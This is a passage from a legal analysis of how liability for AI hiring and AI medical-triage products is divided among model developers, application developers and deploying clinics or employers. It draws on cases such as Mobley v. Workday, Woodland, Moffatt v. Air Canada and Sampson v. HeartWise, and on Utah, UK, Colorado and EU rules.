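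**The 2026 rulings.** HR Dive reports that on 6 March Judge Lin held that job applicants, as well as existing employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday would be directly liable under that law for what it did on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer was liable. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal on the age-law point before the case ends.

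On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and not to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That could weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, but most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the comparison shows little without rejection rates by age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

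No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Workday in fact acted as any employer's agent.

### Whether a vendor can be an agent

Chang (2026) defends Lin's reading in *Algorithm as Agent*, a *Stanford Law Review Online* essay, and gives it a firmer legal basis. A defence seemed necessary because the federal regulator that had supported Mobley in 2024 withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring the following January, and the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to regulators on the meaning of unclear statutes. Chang answers that Lin's theory never depended on the regulator, because Congress left "agent" undefined, and under a 1992 Supreme Court decision an undefined legal term in a federal statute keeps the meaning it has in judge-made law.

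In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has plainly asked Workday to act for it. Control is harder to establish, because the employer cannot see how the software ranks people or supervise it as it works. Chang answers that the law requires only a right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. A client likewise controls a lawyer without being able to check the lawyer's reasoning.

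This answer is sound within its limits, but it is in tension with one of Lin's own reasons. She thought vendor liability was needed partly because Workday's customers did not appear to control its tools tightly. Weak employer control strengthens the reason to hold the vendor responsible, but it also weakens the ordinary case for calling the vendor an agent. An appeals court that gave control more weight than Lin did could reject the agency theory while agreeing about the gap it fills.

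Chang separates agents from toolmakers by how much weight the product carries in the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. When the software recommends and a recruiter decides, the vendor is still an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendation, even though they have the formal right to.

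That test is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on each customer's habits. The developer of a triage product would be an agent at a clinic where nurses approve everything, but a toolmaker at one where they check. The test also gives some support to Workday's argument that a court has to consider each employer separately. Lin answered in 2025 that the applicants' shared complaint concerns the recommendation system itself, however much weight each employer gave it, but she has yet to test that answer against the evidence.

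Chang also cites California regulations from October 2025, which define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated decision system. The agreement between Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than the essay suggests, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's order and the lawyers are arguing for their client. For vendors in California, though, the regulations matter more than the theory, because they apply whether or not federal courts agree with Lin.

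### Makers that accept the liability

Workday is contesting the duties of the job, but some medical AI companies have accepted them. In 2019 the American Medical Association, the largest association of doctors in the United States, adopted a policy on AI that screens, diagnoses or treats patients autonomously. The policy states that developers of such systems are best placed to manage liability for a system failure or a misdiagnosis, and that they must accept this liability, for example by carrying medical liability insurance and stating in their agreements with users that they accept it. Doctors stand to benefit from this policy, but Digital Diagnostics, whose product detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, had already agreed to the arrangement and carries malpractice insurance for the product.

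Utah imposes similar terms on selected companies that test AI under temporary agreements, which relax particular professional rules. Doctronic's product renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and Nolla Health's may diagnose mild acne and prescribe from a list of creams and other topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the terms. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. They may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and patients keep every legal remedy they had before. A Doctronic co-founder told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

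The companies gain independence from clinicians' review in stages. A doctor checks each Doctronic renewal before it reaches a pharmacist until the product has completed 250 renewals in that group of drugs and the state agrees to move to the next stage. According to Healthesystems, the original plan was that doctors would then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it was made. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it would also check a random 10% of later cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the same pattern for its clinical pilots in general, which include Nolla's. Clinicians ordinarily review a product's work in advance at first, and the product moves to lighter monitoring only after it reaches a set rate of agreement with them.

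Early results suggest why the stages matter. Doctronic had advertised 99.2% agreement with doctors, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* notes that this figure came from the company's own review of 500 urgent care cases. In the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the product recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, the product recommended six or seven renewals that the reviewing doctors disagreed with. The sample was small, Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and a disagreement doesn't mean a patient was harmed. But once doctors stop checking renewals first, those are the cases that could lead to a claim under a nurse's or doctor's standard of care.

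The pilots support the argument less than they first appear to. Doctronic built the product, offers the service to patients and employs the doctors, so it is both the application developer and the deployer. Its acceptance of liability is little guide to the position of a company that sells software to somebody else's clinic. Utah has also kept a human in the chain of responsibility, since every prescription goes out under a named doctor's licence, even when no doctor reads it beforehand. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI office acknowledges the board's concerns about how the pilots are supervised.

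### A statute that moves the duty openly

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than Utah, because it releases the human from responsibility for how the car drives itself. Before a car can legally drive itself in Great Britain, a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take on that responsibility. It must have the money and competence to do the job, and it must keep the vehicle driving safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts. The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the standard comes from the people the product replaces.

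The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is not guilty of any offence that arises from how it drives, such as running a red light. If the car signals the person to take over, they become responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover has passed. Throughout the journey, the user-in-charge must also stay fit to drive and keeps duties unrelated to controlling the car, such as having insurance.

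Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not become guilty of the driving offence instead. Hiding safety information from regulators can be a crime. Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out why the car failed to stop. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

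This scheme would improve the position in medicine in two ways. The company agrees to the duty before anyone gets hurt, which avoids a dispute like Mobley's over whether it ever took on the job. The law also does not blame people for decisions they did not make, whereas current law might blame the Utah doctor whose name is on an unread prescription. But driving is easier to hand over, because one company can answer for nearly everything the car does, while a triage product's safety also depends on the clinic's staffing and the local ambulances. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

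### The model developer that never agreed to do triage

The argument applies to the application developer that sold the clinic a triage product, because that developer offered to do triage. The model developer only sold access to a model that answers whatever its customers send it, and it may not know that one of them is asking about chest pain.

Chang's test gives no clear answer here. If responsibility depends on how much weight a product carries in the decision, it should fall on the model's developer, since the model weighs the caller's symptoms. But agency law also requires that the developer agreed to act for someone, and this requirement excludes it. Chang applies the requirement to companies that publish a model for anyone to download, and concludes that an employer who runs such a model alone is responsible for it. The essay does not address the more common case, in which a developer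 sells access under a contract and runs the model on its own computers.

Chang also discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host. The journalist had chosen the question and recognised the falsehood within about an hour and a half, so on Chang's reading, he still decided what to believe. The clinic's patient, by contrast, has no one with medical training between her and the answer, and the company that designed the triage line put her in that position.

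A model developer should take on the nurse's duty only if it took on the nurse's job. It takes on the job if it sells its own triage service, advertises the model to clinics for unsupervised triage, or helps a customer build the product knowing that no clinician will listen. Otherwise it should owe what a careful supplier owes, such as an honest account of known weaknesses. Product law draws a similar line for component makers, and it leaves a similar problem. An application developer with few assets may be the only company that agreed to do triage, so a patient with a good claim against it may collect very little. Utah's insurance requirement addresses that problem, which the agency theory alone does not.

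### Loyalty

A nurse's duty includes more than getting the answer right. Under the American Nurses Association's code of ethics, her primary commitment is to the patient, even though the clinic pays her. Courts have held doctors to a similar duty. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor had to disclose his financial interest in research on a patient's cells before seeking the patient's consent to treatment.

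Agency law does not create a duty of loyalty to the person being judged. An agent owes loyalty to whoever engaged it, so calling Workday the employers' agent lets Mobley sue Workday but does not require it to act in his interest. That matters little in hiring, because recruiters never owed applicants loyalty, but it matters more in triage. Suppose a clinic pays the application developer for each call the product handles without a nurse. The developer can earn more by having the product pass slightly fewer doubtful calls to nurses. Each answer might still be one that a competent nurse could have given, so no single patient could prove a breach, even though the developer had shifted risk onto all of them for money. A nurse who took a bonus for every caller she kept at home could expect her licensing board to ask about it before anyone was hurt.

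Regulators can turn some of this loyalty into rules. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also forbids the company to sell patients' data or use it for advertising. Such rules may protect patients better than a tired nurse's conscience, and the nurses who twice sent Sheena Shannon back to an unresponsive doctor show that a professional's commitment can fail to protect a patient. But a regulator has to foresee each conflict of interest and write a rule against it. A nurse who thinks her clinic's protocol is dangerous can send the caller to hospital anyway and report the clinic afterwards. When a product applies the protocol, someone at the company or the clinic has to object instead,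 and that person may never hear the call.

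## The case that the organisation using the AI keeps the duty

The clinic's patient did not choose the triage product and may not have known the clinic used one. On this view, buying the product changed only how the clinic performs its duty of care. The clinic still owes her that duty, as it did when it paid a nurse to answer the phone.

If the clinic owes only an ordinary duty of care, that helps the patient little, because the clinic meets the duty by being careful in everything it does itself, whatever the product told her. She needs a stricter rule that also makes the clinic responsible for the work it hands over. English law has such a rule for non-delegable duties, but no court has decided whether it extends to software.

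### The swimming lesson

The leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a swimming lesson in school hours and suffered a serious brain injury. An independent contractor, Beryl Stopford, had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Vicarious liability does not cover truly independent contractors, so the girl's lawyers argued that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Two lower courts struck out that argument. The Supreme Court unanimously restored it and sent the case back for a judge to find the facts.

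Lord Sumption asked whether the authority had to be careful only in what its own employees did, or had to ensure that whoever taught the lesson was careful. He held that the second, heavier duty arises in cases with five features:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies a positive duty to protect her.
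3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the care of the claimant that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function.

His main reason was that parents depend on the school. They have to entrust their children to it, and they generally know nothing about the contractors it hires. Only the school can check whether those contractors are competent. He added that schools once used their own staff for most of this work and were vicariously liable for them, so the rule mostly preserves protection that outsourcing would otherwise remove. Lady Hale imagined three girls hurt in identical lessons, one at a fee-paying school, one at a school with its own swimming staff and one at a school that hired a contractor. She thought ordinary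 people would be baffled if only the third girl could not sue her school.

The rule has limits. An organisation that undertakes only to arrange a service is not liable for the provider's carelessness. The Ministry of Defence, for example, was not liable for a hospital it had engaged to treat soldiers' families. In another case, a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory that analysed a tissue sample for someone the hospital was not treating.

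### From a contractor to a product

The clinic's patient fits the first three features well. The rule also applies outside hospitals. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a non-delegable duty to patients treated by self-employed dentists. A stranger who rings a free advice line would find it harder to show that she was in anyone's care.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered the rest of the test in its legal statement of 7 July 2026. It added its discussion of non-delegable duties only in the final version (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026). In its example, an NHS trust (the public body that runs a hospital) buys an AI diagnostic tool from an application developer. The taskforce concluded that the trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. This is because diagnosis is an integral part of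 the care the trust has taken on (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe.

A trust could reply that it bought a tool and delegated nothing. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made metal tool injured a worker's eye. Employers also owe their workers a non-delegable duty, but the House of Lords held that this employer had met it by buying from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result in 1969, but only for employees. The reply is strongest for a product that advises a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis. It is weak for the clinic's phone line, because the product there has taken over the nurse's whole job of asking the questions and deciding what the patient should do.

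The fifth feature is harder to satisfy, because software cannot be negligent. A court could require the patient to prove that the application developer was careless, but she would then face the problem of getting evidence from the makers again. Or it could ask whether a competent nurse would have given the same answer. On the earlier figures, the second approach would make the clinic liable for the ten callers with classic symptoms whom the product kept at home, even if nobody at the developer had been careless. That approach fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a patient would lose protection whenever her clinic replaced a nurse with software. But it stretches *Woodland*, where Lady Hale described a duty to see that whoever does the work does it without fault.

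The taskforce's statement does not bind any court. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one will probably influence them. Still, one example about an NHS trust is weak support for a rule that the Supreme Court described as exceptional.

### The clinician who relies on the tool

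When a clinician uses the product's output, a patient can also allege that the clinician was negligent. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says both cases are likely to remain central.

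The taskforce says a professional can fall short by using a system without checking that it suits the task or that somebody has tested it properly, by using it without understanding it well enough, or by passing on its output without review. Lawyers also risk a breach if they put a client's confidential information into an insecure system or hide their use of AI from the client.

A professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. Mills & Reeve report two more examples: an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of transactions, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents. But a hospital radiologist rarely controls the budget, so if the trust refused to buy the system, the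 better claim is against the trust.

A clinician can therefore face criticism for trusting a tool too much or for ignoring it. Neither criticism applies to a clinician who used a suitable tool, reviewed its output sensibly and still missed the error. In that case, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that there was no breach, which would leave the patient to pursue the companies that made or supplied the tool. That argument should succeed for the clinician but not automatically for the trust, because a non-delegable duty exists to cover harm that the organisation did not cause through its own carelessness.

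### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake without relying on a non-delegable duty. Jake Moffatt had used Air Canada's website to look for a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page which said that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

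Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He also found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

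Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers found carelessness without hearing how anyone had built or tested it. That was easy to accept because the airline had the right answer on its own website. Triage is less simple because ambiguous symptoms can't be checked against a web page. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024) thought the tribunal's analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers.

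The taskforce reached a similar position for England. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it. The court would then look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing or deployment. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises businesses to warn users that a chatbot may be wrong. Such a warning might have helped an airline with a fare dispute, but it would help a clinic much less because English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

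### What the makers still owe

Even if the deployer keeps the duty, the taskforce accepts that an application developer may also owe one to patients if it knew, or should have known, that its product was likely to make errors in reading scans, that radiologists would find those errors difficult to detect, and that those errors would cause harm. Mandagere notes that the taskforce draws on *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a maker of breast implants liable for not adequately warning surgeons that the implants could rupture.

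The condition about detection makes sense where a radiologist also reads the scan and should catch obvious mistakes. On the clinic's phone line, nobody is there to catch any mistake. A court that followed the taskforce's reasoning should find the condition met if the developer knew that no clinician would be listening.

The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman point out that this could discourage developers from fixing problems, but they think the danger of being sued for leaving a known fault in place will usually outweigh this disincentive.

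The model developer is still unlikely to be sued over uses it could not foresee, but the taskforce accepts that the developer may owe a duty where both the use and the harm are foreseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) also quotes the taskforce's view that "a developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable when AI acting autonomously causes harm, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. The words "and/or" do not settle how much of the cost the clinic can pass on, which is the question that matters most to it.

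### Who ends up paying

This approach helps the patient because she knows whom to sue. If the clinic is part of the NHS, she can also expect it to be able to pay. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects that patients will be far more likely to sue the NHS body than the developer.

The objection is that the clinic may be the party least able to find or fix the fault. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy, but its point also applies to triage.

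The difficulty of testing the product supports the committee's view. Suppose again that the product mishandles one chest-pain call in a thousand. A clinic that ran 500 test calls before buying it would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need about 3,000 test calls, which is as many chest-pain calls as it receives in five years. Simulated callers could supply that many calls quickly, but the clinic would still need clinicians to judge the answers. If it did find a mistake, it could not repair the model. Lord Sumption's point that only the school can check its contractors is therefore much weaker when the contractor is software.

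The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected to non-delegable duties in 1956 partly because contractors are often far richer than the people who hire them. Lady Hale answered in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Her answer is a good reason to let the patient sue the clinic when the application developer is a start-up, but a small clinic that depends on one of the largest model developers is in the position Williams described.

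Doctors worry that they will be held personally liable. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, argue that under English negligence law clinicians would probably bear sole liability for harm from software defects. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed a national commission's recognition in September that clinicians could become a "liability sink". A non-delegable duty eases some of this worry, because the patient can sue the organisation without proving that any clinician was careless. It does less for family doctors who own their practices, because they are the organisation the patient would sue.

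Defenders of the rule reply that it settles only who pays the patient first. Lord Blackburn said in the 1880s that someone with a duty of this kind may get an indemnity from a contractor but remains liable to the injured person. The clinic can also seek contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a court order others liable for the same damage to pay a fair share, up to the whole amount. If the clinic pays the patient £200,000 and the court finds the application developer 70% responsible, the clinic recovers £140,000.

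But the clinic can seek contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient. For cloud software in England, that usually means proving that the developer was careless. So if a court holds the clinic to the standard of a competent nurse, the rule that best protects the patient, and finds that the developer was not careless, the clinic bears the whole £200,000. Strict liability for software would solve much of this problem, since the clinic could then seek contribution for a defect without proving carelessness. The government has accepted all 44 of the national commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, but Medical Protection complains that none specifically updates product liability law.

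Until that law changes, the clinic's best protection is the contract it signs when it buys the product. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to require manufacturers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to set out a clear route for recovering the cost of a claim. Buyers can also demand test results, error reports and prompt repairs, which would put pressure on the companies that can make the product safer. A national health service can pool the experience of hundreds of clinics and refuse to buy from suppliers that reject these terms. But a single clinic will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and a liability cap in those terms may leave it paying most of a claim.

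## The case for dividing the duty by stated conditions of use

Makers usually state what a product is for, who may use it and what checks users should make. On this view, these conditions of use should also divide the duty of care. The maker is responsible for harm when users follow the conditions, and the user is responsible when they don't.

For the clinic, the division could be simple. Suppose the application developer's manual tells clinics to keep a nurse on duty to take over any call about chest pain. The developer is responsible if the nurse is there but the product never transfers the call to her, and the clinic is responsible if the product transfers the call but nobody picks up because the clinic has dismissed its nurses.

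No court or legislature has adopted a general rule for AI that divides the duty of care by stated conditions of use. Related rules exist in product law, medicine, discrimination law and European regulation. These rules generally make a maker responsible for the uses it promotes, but they differ on whether it is also responsible for uses it ruled out but could foresee.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

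Intended use is the purpose for which a maker sells its product. In the 1960s American courts disagreed about whether a maker's duty of care is limited to that use. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the widow of a driver killed in a side collision blamed the design of his car's frame. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court held that car makers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash. Manufacturers know that some of their cars will crash, even though that is not what the cars are for. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned it in 1977.

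Foreseeable misuse is use outside the stated purpose that a developer should expect. Suppose a developer sells a voice agent only for booking appointments. Some callers will describe their symptoms anyway, so a careful developer makes the agent transfer any caller who mentions chest pain. The developer does not have to make the agent good at diagnosis. If a clinic rewrites the agent's instructions so that it decides who needs an ambulance, the clinic should bear most of the responsibility for the result.

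### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The American learned intermediary rule lets a drug or device maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The warning goes to the doctor because the doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks, and the doctor then owes the patient a careful decision.

The rule depends on a doctor making that decision. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass immunisation clinic, where no doctor assessed people individually. A federal appeals court held that Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine. Under the general version of this exception in the 1998 *Restatement*, a manufacturer must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

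The clinic's phone line is more like the vaccination queue than a doctor's office, because a developer that sends the clinic's manager a careful list of the product's weaknesses has not warned anyone who will hear the call. The learned intermediary rule also covers only warnings, so a manufacturer that has warned the doctor can still be liable for a defect in the product itself.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in June 2025 that would give makers more protection than that. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would make AI developers immune from civil claims over a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to publish details of the model's training, testing and intended behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations, failure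 modes and suitable uses. The developer would have to update this material within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill went to a Senate committee and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would give professionals information they often lack, but a developer could disclose a fault without fixing it. Suppose a developer knows that its product underrates heart attacks in diabetic patients and could easily correct this. Under ordinary product law, a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could easily have made safer. Under the bill, a developer that had published the weakness would have a strong claim to immunity when a busy doctor missed it, unless a court thought that leaving the fault in place was reckless. The immunity would not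 cover the clinic's phone line, because no professional uses the product there.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a division in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), a case about older, rule-based software. Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old, wanted his heart checked because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. In August 2015 he went to a family medicine clinic in Albertville, Alabama, which had licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a company based in Texas.

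The clinic's staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, where employees typed them into software that compared each result with fixed protocols and marked it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report. Sampson's ultrasound measurements came back as "normal". One of the clinic's doctors later testified that he did not believe HeartWise ever received the images, and that no one had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, agreed that he was healthy and could get on with his life. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found that a congenital heart condition had caused a fatal heart rhythm disturbance.

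His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise, for several reasons:

- The licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. Reading scans, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists were therefore the doctors' responsibility.
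- HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols. Alicia Sampson had not alleged a mistake in either, and she had no evidence of one.
- She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not included that claim and her experts did not support it. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties, and that he blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it.
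- The mistakes she did allege were mistakes in medical care. An Alabama statute governs claims of that kind, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as one in which a licence protected a developer, because the clinic had kept final responsibility for scans and diagnoses. The law firm suggests that companies make clear in their marketing and training that AI supports medical judgment and should not replace it.

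That is a fair account of the result, but the licence shifted less responsibility away from HeartWise than the advice implies. The court accepted that a material mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it left HeartWise responsible for the accuracy of its protocols. Those protocols only sorted single measurements into two groups, whereas their equivalent in an AI triage product is the whole judgment about whether a caller can safely stay at home. A court that followed the same reasoning would leave the developer responsible for much more, provided the patient's lawyers alleged the right fault and found an expert to support it.

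The case also shows how a clear division can leave a job undone. HeartWise never agreed to read the film, and the doctors, whose job it was, had a report with the result "normal". The court revived the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it. It did not decide whether the clinic was careless.

HeartWise did worse on the fraud claim, which concerned its advertising. Its brochure claimed that the programme "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. Alicia Sampson based her claim on HeartWise's website, which she said had made similar promises. The majority held that a jury could find that her husband relied on the website, since his mother thought the family had read it together before making their appointments. Justice Cook disagreed, noting that her husband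 had answered "Sister" when the intake form asked how he had heard about the clinic. The claim survived, but the court did not rule on whether the advertising was false or caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge.

HeartWise licensed its product to doctors as a screening tool, but its brochure for patients came close to promising a diagnosis. If conditions of use are to limit a maker's duty, they have to include what the maker tells prospective patients.

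A general promise of safety is less likely to create a duty than a specific one. Brushwood's *Court rejects liability of health information technology firm for alleged antibiotic overdose* describes a Louisiana case against a company that transmits prescriptions to pharmacies. The patient alleged that a nurse practitioner had prescribed at least twice the proper daily dose of an antibiotic and that it caused kidney failure. He argued that the company should have flagged or stopped the prescription. The court dismissed the claim against the company. It held that no duty to add such a safeguard arose from the company's ability to add one, its stated aim of increasing safety, or its awareness that nurse practitioners sometimes prescribe the wrong dose.

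Brushwood concludes that health professionals cannot shift their duties to technology companies or even share them with those companies. That goes too far for AI triage, because the Louisiana company passed a decision from one professional to another and had not offered to make it. Brushwood also points out that courts began with a similar no-duty rule for pharmacists and then made exceptions, such as for errors obvious on the face of a prescription. Courts may do the same for software companies.

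### Colorado's statute

Colorado has written a division by conditions of use into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never came into force. According to *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026), the old law would have imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which the new law drops.

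The new law's liability section, 6-1-1707, covers claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws when an AI product has materially influenced an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. It does not cover ordinary injury claims, so a claim over a missed heart attack falls outside it unless the patient can show unlawful discrimination. The section is a much better fit for a job applicant in Derek Mobley's position.

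The court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way that the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these meets this condition. If a developer's contract forbids employers to use its tool for choosing managers but its sales staff demonstrate it on managers, the developer has marketed it for that use and cannot rely on the contract.

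Suppose an employer uses a tool sold for ranking warehouse applicants, and the tool unlawfully ranks older people lower. The employer ignored complaints. An older applicant loses $100,000 as a result, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. Neither company has to pay the other's share unless existing law already requires it, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000. If the employer had instead used the tool to choose nurses, and the developer had done nothing to invite that use, the developer would owe nothing under this section.

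The statute also limits how far companies can change this division by contract. An indemnity is void if it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in the discrimination, so a powerful vendor can't make every employer that buys its software pay the vendor's share. However, a developer may keep an indemnity for uses it did not invite if it gave its customers the documentation the law requires. This must cover the product's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, the circumstances in which nobody should use it, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The exception gives developers a reason to tell customers about their products' limits, but developers have basic protection from claims over uninvited uses even without the documentation.

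Two features of the statute weaken it along the AI supply chain. A company that supplies a component does not count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that somebody is building the component into a covered product. A model developer is therefore better off not asking what its customers are building. Health care is also mostly exempt from the rules on notice and documentation, because they do not apply to Colorado providers covered by federal health privacy law or to the companies that process data for them. The exemption does not mention section 1707, but it removes the definitions that section relies on, so it is unclear how a court would apply the liability rule to a clinic.

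### The European division

The EU's AI Act divides regulatory duties instead of damages. It calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the "provider", which here is usually the application developer. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those intended for hiring and for triaging emergency patients.

Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as described in its technical documentation and instructions, but also in its sales materials and statements. A brochure like HeartWise's would therefore help determine the product's purpose.

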